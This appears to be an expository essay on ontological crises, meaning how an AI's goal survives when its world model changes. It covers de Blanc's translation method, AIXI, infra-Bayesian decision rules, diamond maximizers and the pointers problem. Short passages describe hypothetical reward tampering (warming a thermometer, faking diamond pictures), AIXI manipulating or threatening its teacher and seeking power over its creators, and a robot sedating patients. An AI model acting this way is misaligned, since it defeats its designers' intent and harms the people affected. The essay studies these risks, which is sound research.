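# Values defined over computations as a response to ontological crises

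## What happens to a goal when the world model changes

An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its current model of the world no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the standard account. An "ontology" here is the set of states or entities that a world model uses to describe the world. An agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, so people can have ontological crises too. For example, a believer who loses faith in God may find that their life's aims refer to something they no longer believe exists. De Blanc's paper concentrates on artificial agents, for which the problem is sharper because a programmer has to write the goal down.

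### A goal as a function on states

De Blanc assumes that a goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology. If $O_0$ is that ontology, the goal is a function

$$U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$$

and a higher number means a better state. The agent also needs predictions. For each policy π (a rule for choosing actions) its world model gives a probability to each state s, and the value of the policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

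$$V(\pi) = \sum_{s \in O_0} P(s \mid \pi)\, U(s)$$

Suppose the only states are "warm room", with utility 1, and "cold room", with utility 0. If a warm room is 90% likely when the agent lights the stove and 20% likely when it doesn't, the two policies have values of 0.9 and 0.2, so the agent lights the stove.

If the agent then gets a better model with a different set of states, $O_1$, its predictions become probabilities over the members of $O_1$. The function U isn't defined for any of these states, so the agent can't calculate expected utility. It therefore can't rank two plans, even if it predicts the world better than before.

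A designer could prevent this by never letting the ontology change, but de Blanc points out that such an agent would not be very powerful. The designer also can't easily wait for the final ontology before writing the goal, because anyone who assigns utilities by hand has to understand the states in question. Programmers usually understand the states of an ontology they designed, but they are much less likely to understand those of one that an agent learned from experience. Designers therefore tend to define the goal in an early model they can understand, which the agent later replaces.

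De Blanc gives the example of an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, the temperature of a simple gas depends on the average kinetic energy of its atoms, so the agent calculates temperature from the motions of the atoms, and utility from the temperature. If a quantum ontology replaces the classical one, the agent can no longer calculate utility this way, because atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental in a quantum worldview, and the new ontology may not refer to them at all.

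Quantum theory has a concept of temperature, but the function U does not specify how the old concept relates to the new one. A person or procedure has to supply that link.

### Surprise without a crisis

Most of what an agent learns causes no such trouble. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.95 to the heater working, then finds it broken. "Heater broken" was already a state in the model, so the agent moves probability onto it by Bayesian conditioning, $p(X \mid E) = p(X \cap E)/p(E)$, where E is the evidence and X is any proposition. This changes the probabilities but not the set of states, so U still applies.

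Decision theorists have studied a harder case, called "awareness growth", in which an agent starts to consider possibilities that had not occurred to it. Classical Bayesian decision theory does not allow for this, according to *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) find it puzzling that agents apparently learn in which situations to expect an unpleasant gap in their awareness, even though they do not control which contingencies they are unaware of. Drawing on work by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes refinement, where the agent draws finer distinctions within the same space of states, from expansion, where the space gets larger.

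Refining a world model affects a utility function differently from expanding it. After a refinement, every detailed state lies inside one of the old states and can be given that state's utility, though this will be a mistake if the designer would have cared about the new detail. After an expansion, the old states keep their utilities and the new ones have none assigned. The temperature example does not fit either case well, because quantum states replace classical states rather than adding detail to arrangements of classical atoms or adding possibilities alongside them.

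### Three tests for a goal

A goal that comes through a change of ontology in working order has to be defined, determinate and faithful.

A goal is still defined after the world model changes if the new model contains the goal's domain, meaning the things the goal applies to. The temperature goal is no longer defined, because its domain consists of arrangements of atoms, which the new model does not contain.

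A goal is still determinate after the world model changes if the goal and the new model together give each policy one value. For example, suppose an agent's goal is to store as much mass as possible, and it then replaces Newton's physics with Einstein's. Newton's single quantity now has two successors: rest mass, which does not depend on motion, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The agent can keep 10 kg of metal on a shelf, or send 9 kg round a ring at 60% of the speed of light, where relativistic mass is 1.25 times rest mass. The shelf holds more rest mass (10 kg against 9 kg), but the ring holds more relativistic mass (11.25 kg against 10 kg). Both quantities exist in the new physics and match Newton's at everyday speeds, so the old goal does not determine which one the agent should maximize.

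A repaired goal is faithful if it ranks outcomes the way the original goal was meant to. Assigning utility 0 to every state of the new ontology would make the temperature goal defined and determinate, but not faithful. The function covers every new state and gives each policy exactly one value, but it leaves the agent indifferent between a comfortable room and a burning one. Mathematics can settle whether a goal is defined or determinate, but faithfulness depends on what somebody intended, which the function U records only in part.

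### Goals over percepts

The cheapest way to avoid an ontological crisis is to state the goal in terms of the agent's percepts, meaning whatever arrives through its sensors. Models of the outside world come and go, but the set of possible percept sequences stays the same. De Blanc gives AIXI as the example. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In each cycle k it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, up to a final cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines its choice of action in one line (with M here for a universal computer, to keep U for utility):

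$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, M(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs q that produce a given sequence of percepts in response to a given sequence of actions. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and its weight halves with each extra bit of its length ℓ(q), so simpler hypotheses count for more. The square brackets contain the total future reward. The alternating sums and maxima average over possible percepts and pick the best action at each step, in chronological order. AIXI learns by discarding programs whose output conflicts with what has already happened.

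Hutter remarks that any ontology in these programs is only implicit. One program might calculate the percepts by tracking atoms and another by evolving a quantum state. Both output rewards, and the square bracket in AIXI's formula contains only rewards. AIXI can therefore stop modelling the world as atoms without its goal changing, so as a definition of a goal it avoids the ontological crisis. However, no computer can run AIXI exactly, a limitation that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the big crux.

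Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function on histories of actions and percepts. Continuity means roughly that the distant future of a history matters less and less. Utility still depends on what the agent perceives. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the general point that if an agent receives only a stream of observations, what it wants must show in how it steers its observable experience.

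De Blanc considers this escape but rejects it, because the builders of an agent care about the changes it will make to its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. An agent with a goal about the signal may also try to manipulate whatever produces it. For example, if the temperature-keeping agent's reward depends on a thermometer reading, surrounding the thermometer with warm water works as well as warming the room. Supporters of the approach raise this concern too. Hutter's list of open questions about an AIXI robot includes whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward, and Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

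A goal can also concern things the agent never observes. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised this problem in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of Daniel Filan's interview podcast. Kosoy cares about a person's suffering without seeing that person, and an agent built to make paperclips would want paperclips to exist even if it never saw them. A function of observations and actions cannot express either preference directly.

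A designer could sensibly try to save percept-based goals by rewarding only the histories that a warm room would best explain, but deciding what best explains a history takes a world model with rooms and temperatures in it, so the designer faces the original problem again. Percept sequences also provide a fixed domain only while the sensors stay the same, and de Blanc leaves open how his own method would handle replaced sensors.

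That method translates the old utility function into the new ontology. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel instead define the goal over facts about computations. Their agents' beliefs take a form that ordinary probability does not cover.

### Uncertainty without a single probability

Calculating the value of a policy as above requires a single probability for each state, but often nobody has good grounds for choosing one. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. The second is now often called "Knightian uncertainty". One way to represent it is to replace the single probability distribution with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the set as a "credal committee", in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

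The agent then needs a rule for making decisions with a set of distributions. The relevant rule here is worst-case evaluation, in which the agent calculates each plan's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest. Suppose a chimney is either clear or blocked, and the agent knows only that the probability that it is clear is between 0.3 and 0.8. Lighting the stove has utility 10 if the chimney is clear and 0 if it is blocked. An electric heater has utility 5 either way.

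| Plan | Expected utility if P(clear) = 0.3 | Expected utility if P(clear) = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Electric heater | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent picks the heater. If it had used the midpoint probability, 0.55, the stove would have scored 5.5 and won. The worst distribution depends on the plan, so the rule is not equivalent to assuming the same pessimistic probability for every plan. For example, a bet that pays 10 if the chimney is blocked and nothing if it is clear is worth least, 2, when the probability of a clear chimney is at its highest, 0.8.

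Kosoy and Appel work with losses instead of utilities. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to make it small, and the worst case is the highest expected loss. Adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change the ranking, so the losses here can be 10 minus the utilities. The worst-case expected loss is 7 for the stove and 5 for the heater, so the agent again chooses the heater. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series on the mathematics behind their theory, calls choosing the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss the minimax decision rule. The theory's sets of distributions are convex, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. With only two outcomes, a convex set is a range of probabilities, like the one for the chimney.

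Many people choose in a way that fits worst-case evaluation. The classic example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through. Of the urn's 90 balls, 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution supports both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite. With a prize worth 1, the worst-case values are 1/3 for red against 0 for black, and 2/3 for "black or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow", which matches both preferences. This evidence is not conclusive, because people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it, an explanation the encyclopedia credits to Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan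 Weinstein.

Kosoy defends the rule because of the guarantees it provides. In a string of bits, for example, the even-numbered bits might follow a pattern while the odd-numbered ones follow no rule the agent has thought of. An ordinary Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as coin flips. If they are not, Kosoy told Filan, the mismatch can stop the agent from learning the truth about the even bits as well. An agent that uses a set of distributions can avoid making assumptions about the odd bits. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility will be at least the worst-case figure.

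The usual complaint is that the rule is too pessimistic. One alternative, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected utilities. With equal weights, the stove would score 5.5 and beat the heater, but the guarantee would be lost.

How an agent treats missing probabilities can affect what it does even when its goal concerns only percepts. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions partway through a history, and Wyeth and Hutter show that the missing probability can naturally be read either as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays a reward of 1, while action 2 pays 2 but carries a one-half chance each time that the predictions end before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking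 action 2 is worth 2/3 if the break means death, since the agent then earns nothing more. If the break means ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because the lowest reward in the example is 1 and the agent gets at least that at every step from then on. Although the goal is defined, it doesn't determine which policy is better until the designer picks a reading.

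## Translating the old goal into the new model

De Blanc keeps the old utility function U and adds a translation from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. The translation is a map $\varphi: O_1 \to O_0$. To evaluate a new state, the agent applies φ and then U, so its new goal is the composite function U∘φ. A new state may not correspond to exactly one old state, so φ gives each new state s a probability distribution over the old states t, and the new utility is an average:

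$$(U \circ \varphi)(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \varphi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

For example, if a new state counts as 70% "warm room" (utility 1) and 30% "cold room" (utility 0), its utility is 0.7.

In practice, de Blanc expects the agent to have a probability distribution over many ontologies. The programmers would write a utility function for an ontology they understand, and a program would translate it into all the others before anyone turned the agent on. His paper works out the case of one old ontology and one new one.

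### Finite state models

The method applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the current state. Both the move and the reading can be random.

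A model with n states needs one n × n transition matrix $T^x$ for each action x. Column j of this matrix gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action x in state j. The model also needs an output matrix A, whose column j gives the probability of each sensor reading in state j.

In the paper's example, an agent in a corridor believes that the corridor has four places in a row. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table below gives the old model for the action "right". The first four rows are the transition matrix $T_0^R$, and the last three are the output matrix $A_0$.

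| | At place 1 | At place 2 | At place 3 | At place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to place 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to place 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to place 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves to place 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sees the left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sees neither end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sees the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Column 2 of $T_0^R$ has its 1 in row 3, because a step right from place 2 leads to place 3. The matrix for "left" follows the same pattern in the other direction.

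The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The new matrix $T_1^R$ is 5 × 5 and follows the same pattern. A step right from any of the first four places leads to the next one, and a step right from place 5 leads nowhere. In the new output matrix $A_1$, the three middle places all give the reading "neither end".

De Blanc thinks the agent should probably still stand at the right end of the corridor. He finds it less plausible that the agent should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected. Any other answer seems counterintuitive to him.

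### How the method finds φ

He sets three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states changes nothing.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their states, φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of states that preserves the structure.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

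He defends the last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble reality and therefore the other model. This argument is more convincing for two corridor models than for classical and quantum physics, which can predict the same everyday measurements even though their states are very different.

An isomorphism can be reversed, so the method also looks for a map from old states to new ones. De Blanc calls it $\varphi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse. He chooses the two maps together to minimize

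$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \varphi^{-1})$$

(The formula in the paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices. This version follows the paper's prose.)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q approximates a true distribution p:

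$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and infinite if q gives probability zero to something that can happen. For matrices, the method adds up the divergences of the columns, treating each model's own matrix as the truth and the translated matrix as the approximation.

The first sum tests whether the old model can stand in for the new one. Read from the right, $\varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi$ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of action x there, and translates the result back. This prediction should match the new model's. The second sum tests whether the new model can stand in for the old one. Computer scientists call this kind of two-way simulation "bisimulation". The last two terms compare sensor readings, because a state and its translation should look the same to the agent.

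### The corridor result

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none is left. The program found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. The best result of ten runs gave this matrix for φ:

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
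| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix for $\varphi^{-1}$, which translates in the other direction, was:

| | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New place 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New place 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New place 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
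| New place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New place 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column of φ translates one of the five new places into the old places. The new left and right ends map to the old left and right ends, place 2 maps to old place 2, and place 4 maps to old place 3. The middle place splits almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between old places 2 and 3. The old goal gave utility 1 to the right end and 0 elsewhere, so the new utilities are the bottom row of φ, which is 1 for the new right end and 0 for the other four places. The agent should therefore walk to the right end, as intuition suggests.

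The sensor terms help keep the goal at the right end. If φ translated the new right end entirely into an old middle place, the translated model would give probability zero to seeing the right end from there, and the divergence would be infinite. The divergence would be infinite for the same reason if φ translated new place 4 entirely into the old right end, which would make the agent stop one step short.

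The fit is looser in the middle. Stepping right from new place 2 always takes the agent to new place 3. The route through the old model goes from new place 2 to old place 2, then to old place 3, and then back to new place 3 with probability only 0.283 and to new place 4 with probability 0.715. De Blanc's observation that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information holds for the ends but not for the middle of the five places, which returns to itself with probability only 0.276. Some loss is unavoidable because the old model has only four states.

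The method minimizes a quantity that does not include the utility function, so φ depends on the structure of the two models and not on the goal. If an agent could choose φ freely, it could trivially satisfy any goal by translating every new state into the best old state. In the corridor, that map makes the minimized quantity infinite, because it would translate the left end into a place where the agent sees the right end. A scheme that gave each hypothesis about the world its own translation map would lack this protection.

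### Is the translated goal defined?

It is for small models like the corridors, because φ covers every state of the new model. However, the search fails if the new model allows a sensor reading that had zero probability in every state of the old model. The sensor term is then infinite for every φ, so no map is better than any other. This could easily happen, since observing a reading that a model rules out is a good reason to replace the model. Giving every reading at least a small probability in every state would fix the formula.

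Other limits are harder to remove. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and he leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes to others. The method therefore can't yet handle his own example of an agent that moves from classical to quantum physics. In a 2011 forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature" because changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc said he aimed only to open the subject.

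Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, cite the paper as a reason to build explicit mechanisms for handling changes of ontology. They still list identifying a goal's ontology within a world model as an open problem. Their world models are computer programs, which don't come with a list of states like the corridor's.

### Is it determinate?

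Once φ is fixed, each policy has one value, but more than one φ may reach the minimum. Suppose the agent's world consists of an east room and a west room that look identical. The agent can stay or switch rooms, and its goal is to be in the east room. Even if the new model is the same as the old one, two maps reach the minimum of zero. One matches each room with itself, and the other swaps them, which changes the agent's goal to being in the west room. The rooms' names can't be used to choose between the maps, because φ isn't supposed to depend on names.

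A later version of the method can break this tie. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (niplav, 2024) restates the method for Markov decision processes, which are models in which the agent can see the current state. It drops the sensor terms and adds a comparison of the agent's starting states. If the agent knows that it started in the east room, a translation that swaps the rooms now scores worse. If it has no idea where it started, the tie does no harm, because every policy gives it an even chance of being in either room. niplav also proves that, if the translation is exact, repeating any one action earns the same reward in both models, after a linear adjustment to the starting probabilities.

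Hill-climbing from different random starts can end at different local optima, so an agent that stops searching too early may get a goal that depends partly on chance.

Another commenter in the 2011 discussion asked why the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric in its two arguments, and whether this would make an agent change ontologies erratically. The full sum is symmetric, since exchanging the two models and the two maps leaves it unchanged. Repeated translation can still blur a goal. Suppose the original goal was to stand at place 2 of four. In the five-place model, place 2 has utility 1 and the middle has 0.503. If the agent goes back to believing in four places and translates with $\varphi^{-1}$, place 2 has utility 0.851 and place 3, which originally had no utility, has 0.142.

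### Is it faithful?

The corridor goal can be translated by matching the structure of the two models, because the right end of the corridor has an obvious counterpart in the new model that looks and behaves the same. Matching structure works poorly when the new model contains a distinction that the old one lacked and that the designers would have cared about.

Suppose a nursing robot's old model has two states, "distressed" and "well", which produce the sensor readings "crying" and "calm". The robot's goal is for the patient to be well. Its new model adds a state, "sedated", in which the patient is also calm. The only old state with a calm reading is "well", so φ translates "sedated" into "well" and gives it full utility. The new goal is well-defined, but the robot is indifferent between making the patient well and sedating them. To avoid this, a designer could try to identify the patient's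 wellbeing by its meaning instead of its place in the model's structure.

A translation can also be too coarse. Suppose warmer is better, the old model records whole degrees, and the new one records tenths. If φ drops the decimal, 19.0 and 19.9 degrees have the same utility, while 20.0 is a full degree better than 19.9, which is not what someone who wanted a warmer room meant. A probabilistic map can avoid such jumps. If utility in the old corridor rose from 1 at the left end to 4 at the right, the utilities of the five new places would be about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But the method doesn't require utilities to vary smoothly. A designer who wants smoothness has to add that requirement, perhaps as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions, and decide how much weight to give it.

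The agent may also not need to work out φ from scratch, because evidence for a new theory usually shows how the old quantities relate to the new ones, as special relativity does for velocities. niplav proposes starting from a known relation and giving each old option coefficients for the new options it turned out to consist of. If the coefficients add up to less than 1, the old concept was partly confused, and if they add up to 0, the thing never existed. De Blanc's φ cannot express this because it must translate every new state into some mixture of old ones. For example, someone who stopped believing in God would still have to translate each state of a godless world into states of a world with God.

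This alternative carries preferences over to the new options and repairs any contradictions. In niplav's example, an agent prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals. It then learns to classify animals as mammals, insects, birds and fish, and the translated preferences run in a circle. The HodgeRank algorithm removes the circle by giving each option a score that fits the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the number of options. However, niplav shows that the result can depend on whether the agent repairs its preferences after every revision or only after the last.

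The consequences of a bad translation depend on how it distorts the goal. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on the online forum, describes cases ranging from an agent that can no longer comprehend the world, and so poses no threat, to one that endangers humanity. It also warns that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. A slightly distorted goal may be more dangerous than a badly scrambled one because it is harder to notice. If the nursing robot started stacking beds, the staff would switch it off, but they would take a ward full of calm patients as a sign that the robot was working well.

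## Locating what is valued in a learned world model

A designer can define the goal as something in the world, such as the patient's wellbeing, and have the agent look for it in whatever model it currently uses, rather than match whole models to each other. LessWrong calls this the ontology identification problem, which is to create a preference framework that makes an agent optimize the same external facts even as its representation of the world changes.

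### The diamond maximizer

The standard example is *Diamond maximizer*, in which the AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems to have a precise definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the designer doesn't have to convey anything as complicated as human welfare. To set other difficulties aside, Yudkowsky also assumed that the agent has unlimited computing power, a processor that the rest of the universe can't interfere with, and no rivals like itself.

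AIXI can't maximize diamonds, because no general rule finds the carbon atoms in the arbitrary programs that serve as its hypotheses. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* gives an extreme case, in which a program predicts AIXI's webcam by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves and takes up the task of predicting the webcam. Counting diamonds would then require decoding that universe, finding the civilization, and looking for the concept of diamond in its thoughts. Rewarding pictures of diamonds doesn't solve the problem, since the agent could fake them, just as it could warm a thermometer.

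Suppose the designers instead allow only hypotheses that describe universes of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The goal of this agent, "AIXI-atomic", always stays defined, because the agent can't adopt a model without atoms.

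Real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics, so the agent will see results that simple classical universes don't explain. Its best remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer, built from classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer.

Letting the agent believe in quarks would not help if the utility function gave every universe of quarks the same utility c. If such universes have probability p, whatever the agent does, the value of a policy π is

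$$V(\pi) = p\,c + (1-p)\,E[U \mid \pi, \text{classical atoms}]$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the second determines their ranking even if 1 − p is one in a billion. AIXI-atomic's goal is defined and determinate, but it is not faithful, because the amount of diamond in our universe does not affect it.

Common sense suggests that an agent that discovers nuclear physics should redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and keep making diamonds. *Ontology identification* calls this "utility rebinding" but gives no formula for it. The problem could also arise long before the agent discovers any new physics. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and switching to a more efficient representation of diamonds could break their link to its goal.

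### Searching a transparent model

The designers could choose a class of hypotheses general enough to fit any evidence but transparent enough to search. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model of variables that influence one another over time. These networks can represent any computer with bounded memory, and a program can trace causes in them, which it can't do in arbitrary code.

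The program could then look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This gives the wrong answer if something other than diamonds is the most probable cause of the agent's percepts. In a scenario suggested by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a distant superintelligence could run simulations of the agent that the agent can't distinguish from its own situation. The superintelligence could then make the most probable cause of the agent's percepts whatever it chooses.

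A program could also search by description. *Ontology identification* suggests looking for clusters of six small things of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each linked to four similar clusters in a tetrahedral structure. If the program is reliable, the agent can run it again after every revision. But the small things are electrons, protons and neutrons, so the description fits only carbon-12, which has six neutrons. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven. An atom passes the test only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12, and the probability of this is about 0.989⁵, or 0.95. The program would therefore ignore about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond, which would give the agent a reason to purify its carbon.

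A description that leaves out neutrons would count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds. The original goal doesn't determine whether carbon-14 should count, because its authors didn't know about neutrons. Someone who values persons faces a similar question about chimpanzees. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how much to care about a mind that has some of the parts but no recursive language. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities settles this question, even if they don't mean to.

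The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to find the programmers in its new model. If its goal describes them as things built from carbon atoms, it may fail for the same reason it could no longer find diamonds. Programmers may be easier to find than diamonds, though, because they are the cause of the agent's code.

### Rescuing a utility function

When the objects a goal was defined over no longer appear in an agent's world model, we need a standard for judging what should replace them. *Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, proposes that by default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y takes over X's role in the utility function.

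Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then discovered that heat is disordered motion of particles. On the rescuing view, warm water still contains heat, and scientists have found out what heat consists of. Physics alone doesn't imply that there is no heat and that a warm summer is no better than a cold winter. That conclusion also requires the value judgment that only fundamental heat can matter, which people are free to reject.

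Consistency alone is no reason to prefer the rescue. An agent that has erased all its feelings about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. The argument is meant for people who haven't settled on either view, and it relies on their intuition that it would be silly to end up valuing nothing.

The rule works well for the temperature-keeping agent, because the new physics contains a quantity that behaves as heat did. How to apply it is less clear when an old concept covered several things. A person who valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, then learned that they are different, could keep valuing both or decide that the discovery changes how they feel about one of them.

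The rescuer also has to decide which version of the goal to rescue. Suppose someone believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and came to think that this fluid made warmth good. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be odd to value electricity in its place. Arbital suggests rescuing the person's original feeling about warmth instead.

Going back can also discard too much. The Christian belief that God created all souls equal helped produce the movement against slavery. Someone who discarded every conviction that grew out of a false belief could lose the conviction that all sapient beings should have rights. Arbital lists arguments for several ways of deciding which convictions to keep and doesn't choose between them, so designers who follow the same rule could end up with different goals.

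### Ontological crises in humans

People face these choices without having written down a utility function. *Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) begins with a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics.

According to Wei Dai, everyday human models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic. In such a model, the amount of pain someone feels is like a label attached to that person. Physics contains no such labels, and nobody knows how to calculate them from the positions and velocities of particles. People cope by keeping the everyday model and using physics only for particular predictions. This works because they never have to decide which patterns of particles are pain. It might not work in a future where minds can be copied or merged. Someone who wants every person's view to count equally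 would have to decide whether a million copies of one person count as one person or a million.

Wei Dai is less confident than Arbital that values can be rescued. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled translation of their values. Evolution put human world models together haphazardly, and there may be no such translation. In that case some form of nihilism would be reasonable. Someone who favors rescuing values can reply that an imperfect translation is better than valuing nothing, but this doesn't help a person who finds every translation arbitrary.

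He also disputes LessWrong's standard human example, a believer's loss of faith, because an ontology of gods, people and matter is very similar to the same ontology with zero gods, and both are very different from an ontology of particles. One commenter on his essay replied that it seems far harder to deal with a thing that turns out not to exist than with one that turns out not to be fundamental. The rescue rule supports the commenter, because it requires some Y to take over X's role. Particle motion can do this for heat, but in a world without gods nothing obvious can do it for God. A small change of ontology can therefore damage a goal more than a large one.

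### The pointers problem

An AI that tries to serve someone's values has to deal with two world models, the person's and its own. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth works out the difficulty for an idealized person who reasons perfectly from a causal model M. The person picks the action a that maximizes

$$E_M[\,u(\Lambda) \mid \text{do}(a)\,]$$

where "do(a)" means that the person takes action a. Λ stands for the model's latent variables, which the person infers and never observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables, because the eyes receive only light.

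People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. But "other people's happiness" is a variable in each person's model of the world, and it may not correspond to anything outside that model. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, an AI can't do what that person wants.

Wentworth considers two ways an AI might avoid the difficulty. It could show people pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. People would rank a world with mass graves low if they noticed the graves, so the AI could conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news. Or it could describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. The ranking would then depend on how well people can predict the results, and a premodern thinker might have no concepts for judging a plan that uses genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either. If a person's choices never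 affect a distant stranger, the AI can't learn from them how much the person values that stranger's happiness.

The person's utility function is defined over variables in the person's model, but that model's predictions may be wrong. The AI's own model may predict better but contain nothing the utility function applies to. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth expects no answer for ghosts but is more hopeful about trees, because an observer can learn something about other trees by looking at one, and even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern.

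A machine can predict people very well without thinking in their terms. Wentworth gave an example in the comments on his later essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), after a reader objected that a capable AI might solve the problem by understanding what people mean. He described an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by simulating which answers the grader would mark as correct, without using any human concept in its reasoning. To give it a human goal, somebody would have to specify the goal in terms of quantum fields. Wentworth didn't expect a real AI to work this way.

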